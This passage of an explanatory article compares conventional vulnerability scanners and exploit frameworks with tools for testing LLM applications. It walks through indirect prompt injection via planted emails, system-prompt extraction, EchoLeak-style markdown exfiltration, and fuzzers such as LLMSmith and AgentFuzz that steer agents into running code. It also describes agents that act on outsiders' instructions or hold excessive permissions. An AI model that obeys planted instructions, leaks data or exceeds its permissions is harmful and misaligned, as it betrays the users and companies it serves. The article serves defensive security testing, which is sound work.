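# Automated vulnerability scanners and exploit frameworks for large language model applications

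## Vulnerability scanners, exploit frameworks and how an LLM application is built

A vulnerability scanner is a program that runs many prepared checks against a target and reports which ones found a weakness. An exploit framework is a toolkit that stores working attacks as interchangeable modules that a tester can configure and run against new targets. For decades, security teams have used scanners to find possible weaknesses in networks, servers and websites, and exploit frameworks to show that an attacker could get in.

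Developers are now building vulnerability scanners and exploit frameworks for large language model (LLM) applications. An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM application is software that passes text to an LLM and uses its output, often with stored documents and tools attached. One open-source scanner for language models is garak, whose developers liken it to Nmap, a network scanner, and Metasploit, an exploit framework. How well the comparison holds depends on the assumptions built into the older tools.

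### From an open port to a known flaw

A computer on a network offers services, such as a web server or a mail server, through numbered ports. A scan first finds which ports answer, then identifies the service behind each one. Nmap's *Technique Described* explains how Nmap does this. After connecting to an open port, Nmap sends nothing and listens for about five seconds, because many services send a greeting when a client connects. A mail server's greeting, for example, may contain the name Sendmail and the version number 8.12.3. Nmap compares what it receives with about 3,000 stored patterns, which can also be used to extract the version number.

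If the greeting reveals only the type of service, or if no greeting comes, Nmap sends short prepared messages that tend to draw a reply from particular kinds of software. It starts with the messages that suit the port number (a plain web request for port 80, for example), compares each reply with further patterns and stops at the first full match. Nmap can recognise only software that someone has already recorded, so when a reply matches nothing, it prints the reply as a "fingerprint", which its developers encourage users to submit if they know what the service was.

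After identifying the version, a scanner still has to find any vulnerabilities. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes two ways to do this. The scanner can look the version up in a database of versions with known flaws, or it can send the system an attack pattern and compare the system's behaviour and output with the signatures of known vulnerabilities. A signature is a stored description of how a flaw appears from outside the system.

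Both methods fail fairly often. An administrator can change the greeting to hide the real version, and the signature database lacks whatever its maintainers have not yet added. NIST warns of high rates of false positives (reported flaws that do not exist) and false negatives (real flaws that the scanner misses), and of findings that are correct but irrelevant. For example, a scanner may rate a file server a moderate risk because it transmits passwords unencrypted, even though the server is public and uses no passwords. Scanners also rate each weakness separately, though several minor ones may add up to a serious one. NIST advises having a specialist interpret the results, so conventional scanning is much less automatic than its reputation suggests.

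### Reading the code and running the program

Anyone who has the source code can also look for flaws with static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021), in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, note that static analysis tools can point to the exact file and line of a weakness, but they have difficulty with faults in authentication and access control, and some of their warnings are false.

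Dynamic testing runs the program on a set of test cases and examines the output. It produces few false positives because the tester has seen the failure happen. A web application scanner, for example, submits text and clicks buttons as a visitor would, and looks for small signs of trouble, such as the name of an internal database table in an error message.

Fuzzing is dynamic testing with a very large number of generated inputs, many of them malformed. The word goes back to a 1990 paper by Barton Miller and colleagues, which used "fuzz" for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Purely random input tests little of a program's code. If a field requires a date, for example, the program will reject nearly all random input, and the code that processes the date rarely runs. Modern fuzzers therefore alter valid inputs or build new ones from a grammar, and many track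 which parts of the code each input reaches.

A fuzzer that tries millions of inputs also needs an automatic way to tell when one of them has done harm. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) calls this the bug oracle, a program that determines whether a given run violated a specific security policy. For early fuzzers, the policy was that the program must not crash. The term also applies to attacks of every kind, where the oracle is whatever decides whether an attack succeeded.

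### What an exploit framework adds

A scanner reports suspected vulnerabilities, and somebody has to find out which of them an attacker could use. Metasploit is a free, open-source framework for doing that. It is built from modules, which *Metasploit Framework*, the documentation from Rapid7, the company behind it, groups by what they do. An exploit module runs a sequence of commands against a specific vulnerability. A payload is the code that runs on the target after the exploit succeeds, for instance to open a command shell. Auxiliary modules, such as scanners and fuzzers, carry no payload.

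Exploits and payloads are interchangeable because they are separate. Someone writing a new exploit can use the framework's existing code for opening a shell, and a tester can use one payload with many exploits, as long as they suit the same kind of system. The console in Metasploit's introductory guide, recorded in September 2023, listed 2,357 exploits and 1,387 payloads.

An exploit module also has to specify where it works. The template in Metasploit's guide for module authors has a field listing the target systems or software versions, each with the data that the exploit needs there, such as a memory address. Another field sets limits on the payload, such as byte values that it must not contain. The module's author then writes the exploit and, where possible, a separate check for testing a target before the attack. Each module has a reliability rank on a seven-step scale and notes on whether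 it may crash the target, whether it can open a session repeatedly and what traces it leaves. According to the guide, modules need these labels because a tester who has a few days to break into a large network has no time to rebuild the vulnerable system in a laboratory and debug somebody else's exploit.

The introductory guide shows a complete run against Metasploitable2, a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine. The tester picks an exploit, enters the target's network address and their own, chooses a payload and starts the exploit. The payload makes the target connect back to the tester's machine. Metasploit then sends a command over that connection to print a random string. Receiving the same string back confirms that the attack worked, without anyone having to judge the result, and Metasploit opens a session in which the tester can type commands. The guide shows the run twice, with a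 different random string each time and the same outcome.

### The parts of an LLM application

The example from here on is an email assistant that a company provides to its employees. It reads the employee's inbox, searches company documents, fetches web pages, and writes and runs Python, for example to add up a column of figures. It can also write and send replies. Five parts matter for its security.

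| Part | In the email assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions on how to behave and what to keep confidential | The developer |
| User input | The employee's request | The employee |
| Retrieved content | Emails, company documents, web pages | Anyone who can send an email, edit a document or publish a page |
| Tools | Functions that search, fetch, send mail and run Python | The developer supplies them; the model's output determines when they run and on what |
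| Code that consumes the output | Ordinary software that displays replies, calls tools and starts the Python | The developer |

Suppose the employee asks whether a supplier's latest invoice agrees with the contract. The application sends the model the system prompt, a description of the tools and the request. The model outputs text in an agreed format that names a tool and the action to take with it, such as a search of the inbox for the invoice. Ordinary code reads that output, runs the search, adds the email it found to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. The model then outputs a request for the contract, next a few lines of Python to compare the totals, and finally an answer for the employee. An application that chooses actions and carries them out through tools in this way is called an agent.

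In every round the model receives a single text. The developer can label its parts and train or instruct the model to respect the labels, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the model will treat the supplier's email as material to read and the system prompt as instructions to follow. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls an LLM system "inherently confusable".

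The title of that post refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site passes them to the database, which executes them. An NCSC technical director, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, attributes SQL injection to "'data' and 'instructions' being handled incorrectly", and prompt injection clearly involves a similar problem. But programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the data can never run as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. For this reason, the NCSC warned in December 2025 against treating the two attacks alike and, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, thinks prompt injection may prove worse.

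### Injection, jailbreaks and four ways to fail

Direct prompt injection is input typed by the user that makes the model disregard its developer's instructions. The user is the attacker, and the developer is usually the victim.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The user may be innocent and never see the planted text. Kai Greshake and colleagues were the first to study the attack systematically, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), demonstrating it on applications they had built and on Microsoft's Bing Chat. They argued that an LLM inside an application no longer has controlled input and output channels. It takes in whatever the application retrieves and can call other software, so an attacker can reach a user without direct access to the user's machine.

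A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse. It has to overcome that training, regardless of what the developer wrote in the system prompt. An attacker can combine jailbreaking with prompt injection, for example by planting a jailbreak in a web page, but the two need separate tests. A model that never writes abuse may still forward a confidential file in response to a polite request in an email.

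The email assistant could fail in at least these four ways:

- The application runs the model's Python without isolation, on the same machine as its own files and passwords, so that whoever can influence the code can reach them too.
- An outsider sends an email with planted instructions, and the assistant responds by sending a company document to the outsider's address.
- A user gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt, including whatever the developer meant to keep confidential.
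- The assistant writes an abusive reply.

Missing isolation is an ordinary software fault that someone could find by reading the code, without sending the model any messages. The planted email is indirect injection, and the damage it can do depends on the tools the model can use. NCSC advises designers to assume it could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to those tools. Extracting the system prompt is typically direct injection. An abusive reply may result from a jailbreak, but it can also occur without an attacker.

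### Three assumptions

Conventional scanning assumes that a flaw has a recognisable signature, that a tool can detect when an attack has succeeded, and that the same input gives the same result.

Nmap's patterns and every vulnerability database rely on the assumption about signatures. It works because many copies of the same software share the same flaw; according to Metasploit's guide, a bug is usually specific to a particular range of versions or even builds. The assumption works reasonably well for the missing isolation around the Python tool, which is visible in the code or the configuration. It is a poor fit for the planted email because the same instruction can be worded in countless ways, in any language, and the email exploits the model's ordinary ability to act on what it reads.

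An attack's success is easy to observe when a program crashes or a random string comes back over the network. Manès and colleagues point out that fuzzing can test any security policy whose violation shows in a run of the program. The document sent to an outsider meets that standard, because a tool can check the outgoing mail for the message. A leaked system prompt is harder to detect, because the assistant may paraphrase it or reveal only half, and a tool that compares text literally would miss both. For the abusive reply, a person or program has to judge from the text alone whether a curt answer to a rude customer counts as abuse.

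Even tests of ordinary software are not perfectly repeatable. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) traces randomness in fuzzing to process scheduling, the system clock and shared files, among other sources. Black and colleagues recommend saving each input that caused a failure and adding it to the regular tests. They add that when a failure is non-deterministic, as can happen in programs with several threads, developers may be unable to use the recorded run to understand and fix the bug. Randomness is a minor problem for conventional tools, but it is commonly part of an LLM application's design, since the software usually picks each next word at random, weighted by the model's scores. The same planted email, sent twice to an unchanged assistant, may succeed once and fail once.

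## Which weaknesses a scanner can look for

A scanner for LLM applications has to check for broad classes of failure, because no database could list every wording that makes a language model misbehave. Four public catalogues define such classes. Two come from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, and two from MITRE, an American research organisation.

### Four catalogues

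The best-known catalogue is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose current, third edition is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The remaining five, in order, are unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. The 2025 edition had the same ten categories, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP has since changed the rank of eight and widened "system prompt leakage" into "hidden context exposure".

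For its new ranking, OWASP weighed practitioners' votes against thousands of recorded incidents, and the two sometimes differed sharply. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger. Misinformation ranked far higher by incidents than by votes, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. A high place on the list is therefore only a rough guide to a risk's importance, and it doesn't indicate how well a tool can test for that risk.

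OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its classes include agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, and insecure communication between agents, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. One class can lead to another. Straiker, which sells security tests for agents, describes such a chain in *OWASP just released its first top 10 for agentic AI*. A hijacked goal leads to the misuse of a tool, the failure cascades, and people miss it because they trust the agent's confident output. A scanner that checks each class separately might report four findings for that one incident, or rate each of them as minor.

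MITRE's ATLAS is a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, and of mitigations, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out), and a technique is a way of achieving it. The May 2026 version had 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of the data. These numbers will date quickly because MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. A project with industry partners has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques since 2024. Users can now filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones.

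The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also run by MITRE, classifies the mistakes that make attacks possible. Two of its entries concern a model's input and output directly:

- CWE-1427 applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell user input from the developer's directives.
- CWE-1426 applies when a product does not sufficiently check a model's output against the intended security, content or privacy policy.

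The email with planted instructions that gets the assistant to send out a company document falls under prompt injection in OWASP's LLM list and probably under goal hijack in the agentic list. In ATLAS, it is a technique that serves the tactic of exfiltration. CWE would record the mistake in the application, such as mixing the email with its own instructions.

CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, from April 2026, says it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks from the weaknesses underlying them. The CWE entry for output validation, CWE-1426, as it stood in April 2025, discourages analysts from using it to label real vulnerabilities and directs most cases of prompt injection to CWE-77, the much older entry for command injection. The entry for prompt input allows this use but warns that indirect injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause. Two scanners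 that follow this advice could therefore assign different CWE numbers to the same planted email.

CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 weaknesses found in products that use AI. Only four are specific to AI, while the other 13 are common in all kinds of software, and security tools have looked for many of them for years. Tools that read CWE's data automatically may need updating because the format changes in version 5.0, which CWE's *News & Events* (2026) dates to 28 October 2026.

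### Sorting the classes by test

None of the four catalogues groups weaknesses by how a machine could test for them. CWE comes closest because its entries list detection methods. It suggests testing for both CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 by attacking the running product with known techniques, adapted to the model or system, and having a person or program interpret the results. It adds that a design review can help but works best alongside these tests.

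The table below groups OWASP's classes by the kind of test they need. Some could fit in more than one row. Excessive agency, for example, is visible both in an agent's list of permissions and in how the agent uses them.

| What the tool does | Classes it can test | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the code or configuration | Improper output handling, excessive agency, missing limits on consumption | The assistant has permission to delete emails, though no feature needs it |
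| Identifies components and compares them with records of malicious or outdated ones | Supply chain risks, some data and model poisoning | The application includes an old version of a library with a published flaw |
| Runs the application and looks for an observable effect | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses | A planted email makes the assistant send a document to the tester's address |
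| Runs the application and judges the text | Misinformation, harmful content | The assistant states that an invoice agrees with the contract when it does not |

Checks of code and components need no messages to the model, and existing security tools can perform many of them. To look for an effect, the tester needs a running copy of the application, with tools and data that an attack can safely reach. Judging text is even harder. To catch the mistake about the invoice, the scanner would have to determine what the contract says, which is the assistant's own task.

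### Prompt injection and unsafe output

In a few applications, ordinary code can prevent prompt injection. One example in CWE is a small program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The user should type two entry numbers, but an attacker adds another request after the second number, and the chatbot carries that out too. A check that accepts only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits prevents this. A scanner can read the source code and report that the check is missing.

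The email assistant cannot use this remedy, because emails may contain any text. A scanner has to send it planted emails and check what it does. Even then, the scanner may cover only part of prompt injection. Invicti notes that the 2026 edition extends prompt injection to attacks that cross media, such as instructions hidden in an image, and attacks that persist in an agent's memory. A tool that sends one message and checks one reply will miss both.

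Improper output handling is much easier to detect automatically. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as insufficient checking of a model's output before it reaches other software. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so the flaw in effect gives users indirect access to extra functions. CWE cites a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but did not properly check what the model returned. This allowed cross-site scripting, in which a page runs a script supplied by an attacker. The faulty component is ordinary web code, and a program can trace the model's output to it. In the email assistant, the code that starts the model's Python needs the same checks.

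OWASP moved this class down to tenth place in 2026, while prompt injection stayed first. A team that buys a scanner for its coverage of the Top 10 should therefore ask which classes the tool tests thoroughly, because those may be the ones ranked lowest.

### Leaks and permissions

Sensitive information disclosure occurs when an application exposes confidential data through an unauthorised channel. A tester can put a unique string in a confidential document, log in as a user who isn't allowed to read it, and search the assistant's replies for the string. An exact match is strong evidence of a leak, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of safety because the search would miss a paraphrase.

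Hidden context exposure is the disclosure of material that the developer gives the model but does not intend users to see, such as the system prompt, tool descriptions and policy text. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of this material and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. Developers should also not rely on hidden context alone to control what a user is authorised to do.

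CWE illustrates the problem with an agent that tells jokes and has a secret token in its system prompt. When a user asks what it has been told about the secret, it answers with a joke and the token. CWE first proposes adding an instruction to refuse such requests, and states that this significantly reduces the risk. That seems optimistic, since the model still receives the token and another wording may get the model to reveal it. CWE also suggests redesigning the agent so that its instructions contain no secret, which is sounder. It is also easier to verify, because a program can search the system prompt for anything that looks like a password, while a test of the refusal covers only the wordings somebody thought to try.

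Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its main causes are excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The email assistant would have too much functionality if it included a tool for deleting documents, too many permissions if its search could open every employee's inbox, and too much autonomy if it sent contracts without asking anyone. CWE lists "excessive agency" as another term for an older weakness, CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges.

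A scanner can easily list an agent's tools and permissions, but it cannot determine from the list which are unnecessary, because that depends on the agent's job. Someone has to specify what the agent needs before a scanner can report the excess. Removing excess permissions is worthwhile even if prompt injection remains possible, because an attacker cannot use the agent to send payroll files that it has no permission to open.

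### Poisoned documents, invented packages and runaway costs

Many LLM applications look up documents before they answer. They often store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. An attacker who can add a document may write it so that the application retrieves it for a particular question. For example, the email assistant could retrieve a page of false bank details whenever someone asks how to pay a certain supplier.

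A tester can easily check whether the application retrieves a planted document by adding a marked one from an account with few rights and asking a relevant question from another account. Deciding whether the document then misled the assistant may require judgement. Separation between customers needs its own test because, according to SC Media, attackers may be able to infer the contents of other customers' documents even when the login system works. Poisoned training data is harder to test for, because the model may behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and the tester does not know the phrase.

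A model that writes Python sometimes calls for a package that does not exist, a form of misinformation that creates a security risk. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that developers download from a public registry. An attacker who notices the invented name can register it and upload malicious code, and the next person or agent to install the package will run that code.

Detecting false statements usually requires a judge who knows the facts, but a scanner can check package names against the package registry. It can ask the model for code, extract the package names and look each one up. This check misses the most dangerous case, in which an attacker has already registered a name the model invented, because the lookup succeeds. A stricter check would compare the names with an older copy of the registry, but it would also flag genuine new packages.

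Unbounded consumption means that an application lets users run the model without adequate limits. An attacker can use this to disrupt the service, run up costs or copy the model by collecting its answers. The 2026 edition emphasises what Invicti calls "cost asymmetry", where a request that costs the attacker almost nothing causes a great deal of computation. Obvious targets include reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, and agents that can get stuck calling the same tool. A scanner can measure output length, time taken and the number of tool calls, and check the configuration for a quota. The developer still has to set the limit, because an hour's work may be excessive for a question about one invoice but reasonable for an audit of a year's accounts.

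### When is a failure a vulnerability?

Testing for prompt injection, like testing permissions and costs, requires someone to state what the application should do. The developers of the scanner garak argue that what counts as an attack depends on what the application's builder intended. On this view, the same output can be a security failure in one product and normal service in another.

A scanner that looks only at outgoing mail cannot always distinguish a breach from a legitimate email. Suppose the email assistant sends a contract to a supplier's lawyer. This is legitimate if the employee asked for it, but it is a breach if the employee asked only for a summary of the day's emails and one of those emails contained an instruction to send the contract. The tool call, the document and the recipient can be identical in both cases.

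In a third, less clear case, the employee writes, "Please deal with the lawyer's email," and the email asks for the contract. If the assistant sends it, it has followed an outsider's instruction, but the employee arguably gave it permission. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on the company's rules, which might require an employee to name any document before it leaves or to approve each new recipient. Once such a rule exists, a program can check the outgoing mail and the employee's request against it.

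Testers can avoid the ambiguity by choosing a scenario in which sending an email has no innocent explanation. If the employee asks only for a summary, any email that goes out counts as a failure. This test does not cover tasks that include sending documents, where a planted request is hardest to distinguish from a real one.

Conventional testing depends on policy too, but hardly any developer wants a program to crash, so nobody has to write that policy down. Some failures of LLM applications are just as uncontroversial, such as an assistant giving a company's passwords to strangers. The garak developers' argument therefore matters least for stolen credentials, more for documents that the assistant may sometimes send, and most for content. A violent scene may be acceptable in a tool for novelists but not in a bank's chatbot. CWE-1426 allows for these differences by referring to the "intended"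 policy without specifying one.

### What counts as a security flaw in practice

Software companies and researchers record individual vulnerabilities in CVE, a public list whose numbered entries usually name the affected product and versions. Few entries cite the weakness class for prompt injection. GCVE's vulnerability database page for the class, *CWE-1427*, showed 19 in August 2026. The most recent was a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let injected instructions bypass the step where a user consents to a command.

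Other records also describe an attacker crossing a boundary. GCVE's *CWE-1427* reports that prompt injection could extract the contents of a private issue in GitLab, a software development platform. GCVE's *CWE-1426* describes a flaw in Mattermost, a workplace chat program, which failed to restrict which domains the model could have it contact, so one user could extract data from a server accessible to another. In each of these records somebody obtained data or bypassed a control, and none is about a model that merely wrote something offensive, but they are too few to establish a general rule.

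The records also allow simple scanning by version number. The GitLab entry lists the affected versions, so a conventional tool can find a vulnerable installation without sending any prompts. This works only after someone has published the flaw, and it does not help with applications a company has built for itself.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a well-known attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* cites it as proof that data theft can be "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* describes such an attack on Copilot, which Microsoft patched in May 2025. Copilot leaked secrets through rendered markdown, a plain-text notation for links, images and other formatting. An application that displays a markdown image normally fetches it from the address in the text. If an attacker gets the model to write an address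 that points to the attacker's server and contains a secret, the server receives the secret when the application requests the image.

EchoLeak is clearly a security flaw because data reached someone who had no right to it, however one judges the text Copilot produced. A scanner can test for the same effect by planting a harmless secret and checking whether it reaches a server that records incoming requests.

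Bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, have made a similar distinction. When OpenAI launched its programme in April 2023, the rules excluded reports about the content of a model's replies unless the reporter could show a security effect on one of the services covered. CWE is broader, and its entry for prompt injection mentions racial slurs as a possible consequence alongside the execution of an attacker's code. A scanner's report may also include both kinds of problem, so a company has to decide which findings go to its security team and which go to the people responsible for what the assistant writes.

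## Scanning the code and components around the model

The flaws in the code around a model are mostly familiar. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 security advisories about LLM-related packages on GitHub. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding a program's objects from untrusted data), with 22 each. The study found no implementation weakness unique to LLM software.

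However, attackers often reach the flaw by a new route. On an ordinary website, malicious text goes from a form to the vulnerable code. In an LLM application, it may first pass through the model, and conventional analysis tools have no rule for tracking it through that step.

### Following untrusted text to a dangerous operation

Taint analysis traces untrusted data from the point where it enters a program, called the source, to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, called the sink. Anything the program computes from tainted data is also tainted, unless it passes through a sanitiser, which is code that removes or rejects harmful content. The tool reports each path from a source to a sink without a sanitiser.

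The tool cannot follow data through a model as it would through a function, because no line of code copies a word from the prompt into the reply. Its developer therefore adds a rule that marks a model's output as tainted whenever the input is tainted. The rule is cautious and coarse, since it treats all output from tainted input as something an attacker could have chosen.

In the email assistant, suppose a supplier's email contains planted instructions about how to compare the invoice with the contract. The path looks like this:

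| What the assistant does | What the taint analysis records |
|---|---|
| Fetches the supplier's email | The email text is untrusted (source) |
| Adds the email to the prompt | The prompt is tainted |
| Sends the prompt to the model, which returns Python | By the special rule, the reply is tainted |
| Extracts the Python from the reply | The Python is tainted |
| Passes it to `exec`, a function that runs text as code | Tainted data reaches code execution (sink) |

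The tool would report the line where the email enters, the functions it passes through and the call to `exec`, probably under the CWE number for code injection. It would not produce a malicious email or show that a particular email can make the model write harmful Python. It would show only that nothing in the code would stop the Python from running.

Other sinks work the same way. If the assistant lets the model write database queries, a planted email could lead to a query that reads or deletes the wrong records. If the assistant fetches any web address the model outputs, an attacker may get the company's server to contact internal systems that outsiders cannot reach, which is called server-side request forgery.

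The usual remedies do not always work in these applications. The standard protection against SQL injection keeps a fixed command separate from the data, so it fails if the model writes the whole query. The developer can instead restrict the database account, for example to reading a few tables. The Python tool exists to run the model's code, so the path in the table will be present even in a well-built assistant, whose safety depends on where the code runs. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a web application that solves mathematical problems by running model-written code, which an attacker might use to encrypt a connected database. A scanner will report every such application if it cannot recognise isolation, and will miss those with leaky isolation if it accepts any isolation as sufficient.

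*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied taint analysis to LLM applications and reported paths across 75 open-source repositories. Developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. These counts depend partly on which developers reply, so they are a minimum for the number of flaws found and a poor measure of the tool's accuracy.

### LLMSmith's search for code execution

Many developers build their applications on frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which provide ready-made code for prompts, tools and model calls. A flaw in a framework can affect every application that uses the faulty function. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024), Liu, Deng and colleagues used a tool called LLMSmith to look for framework flaws that allow remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine.

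LLMSmith works backwards from functions that run code, such as `exec`. It searches the framework's files for the function's name, finds which functions in those files call it, and repeats the search for each caller until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. The resulting call chain is weaker evidence than a taint path, because it shows that one function can lead to another without showing that the user's text reaches the function that runs code. The researchers left out data-flow analysis, which is slow on large frameworks, and checked the chains by hand.

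This shortcut let LLMSmith extract 51 call chains from 11 frameworks in under a minute. PyCG, an existing tool that maps function calls in Python, found 13 and produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex after 24 hours. Seven of LLMSmith's 51 chains did not allow arbitrary code execution, a false-positive rate of 13.7%. Some of these seven were real call chains but harmless. Auto-GPT, for instance, ran the code in a Docker container, isolated from the host machine.

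The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE numbers. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt, while the other three needed a web request or a malicious file.

A flaw in a framework does not prove that any particular application is vulnerable, so the researchers also attacked 51 applications, 24 with public source code and 27 without. They chose applications that used the vulnerable functions or resembled applications that did. They used LLMSmith's prompts to try to make each one run system commands. Because a model can output a plausible result for a command that never ran, they first used LLMSmith to test whether each application could hash a random string (producing a fingerprint that is infeasible to work out without running code),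 decode another string and do a long calculation. An application had to get at least two of the three right.

The attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51 applications, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection. Fourteen gave the attacker a remote shell on the server. The researchers had picked applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so this success rate is not an estimate for LLM applications in general. The attacks succeeded much more often against applications with public source code (14 of 24) than against those without it (3 of 27). Access to the code does not explain the whole gap, because nine of the applications without public source could not execute code at all.

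Two applications resisted attack because they ran the model's Python code in the user's browser, using a version of Python called Pyodide. This keeps the code off the server, but Pyodide supports fewer libraries and can be very slow to load.

### AgentFuzz's search for a working prompt

A call chain to a dangerous function doesn't show whether anyone can reach that function by talking to the application. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built AgentFuzz to test this by running the application (*Make Agent Defeat Agent*, 2025). AgentFuzz is a directed fuzzer, which means it picks a dangerous function, or sink, in advance and keeps revising its inputs to get closer to reaching it.

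One flaw it found shows the difficulty. An open-source agent has three tools: an ordinary document search, a web search, and a document search that also checks permissions. Only the last passes part of its input to `eval`, another function that runs text as code, and only when the input contains a certain keyword. Random characters will never reach `eval`, and a sensible request for a document will probably make the model choose the ordinary search. The request has to suggest a permission check, and the model has to copy the keyword and the attacker's code into the tool's input.

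AgentFuzz proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the sinks in the source code and traces their callers backwards, as LLMSmith does, but with a longer list of dangerous functions.
2. It gives the names in each call chain to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which infers what the tool is for and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use it. This first prompt is called a seed.
3. It sends the seed to the running agent and records which functions run.
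4. It scores the seeds, selects the best one and revises it, then runs it again.
5. When a prompt reaches the sink, it inserts a harmless piece of test code and monitors the sink to see whether that code arrives.

The natural-language seeds depend on programmers' habit of naming functions after what they do. When the researchers replaced these seeds with standard attack prompts, AgentFuzz found 19 flaws instead of 34.

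The score that decides which seed to revise is

F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P

S is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the purpose of the target tool. D is 1 divided by the smallest number of steps between those functions and the sink in a map of the program. If the map has no route between them, D is 0. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz selects the same seed or call chain, so that AgentFuzz doesn't keep trying one that makes no progress.

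With these weights, meaning (S) counts for far more than distance (D). S can add up to 5 points, while D adds at most half a point when the sink is one or more steps away. The researchers' test results fit this weighting, since AgentFuzz found 26 flaws when it picked seeds at random and 27 when it used distance without the meaning score.

AgentFuzz can revise a seed in two ways. If the agent chose the wrong tool, GPT-4o rewords the request using a record of earlier attempts. If the agent chose the right tool but the input failed a condition in the code, AgentFuzz works out the value needed with a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. It then finds the longest piece of text that the prompt and the tool's input share, and replaces it in the prompt with this value. This relies on the model copying data from the request unchanged, so it would be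 harder with a model that summarised or translated the request.

### How many flaws did it miss?

The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, which contained 828 sinks. It reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, and manual review confirmed them all. Twenty-three had received CVE numbers, according to the paper's abstract and results table, though 27 appears in one sentence. Testing took an average of about three and a half hours of computing time per agent, and the researchers put the model's cost at no more than $6.90 per agent.

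The precision is believable because AgentFuzz reports a flaw only after the test code reaches the sink. Recall, the share of all real flaws that a tool finds, is harder to establish because nobody has a complete list. The paper reports 97% recall, based on 35 verified flaws, but AgentFuzz had found 34 of those, and the older tool used for comparison added none.

The researchers also manually checked 83 randomly chosen sinks where AgentFuzz had reported nothing, which gives a better guide to its recall. Users could not control the input in 78 of them, four had adequate sanitisers, and one was vulnerable. If that rate held for all the unreported sinks, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws and its recall would be nearer 80%. This estimate is based on a single miss, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

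The missed flaw was in the agent Devika, which stored the attacker's text and executed it only during a second interaction in the same chat. AgentFuzz is designed for flaws that a single prompt can trigger. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) targets flaws that involve several tools, such as when one tool saves a file and another later runs it.

LLMSmith, the older tool in the comparison, produced 342 reports, of which only 10 were correct, a false-alarm rate of about 97%. Its developers had measured 13.7%, but they tested it on frameworks, whose public functions often exist to run the model's code, so a chain from one of them to `exec` usually matters. The comparison used complete applications, which contain many dangerous calls that no prompt can influence. LLMSmith's design also includes a manual check of the chains, which its developers could manage for 51 but which would be tedious for 342. Buyers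 should therefore ask what kind of software the false-alarm rate in a scanner's documentation came from.

LLMSmith also missed 25 flaws. Nine involved calls it couldn't trace, and the other 16 involved dangerous functions that were not on its short list. That list is easy to extend, so the comparison exaggerates the weakness of static scanning as a method.

### A path that needs persuasion

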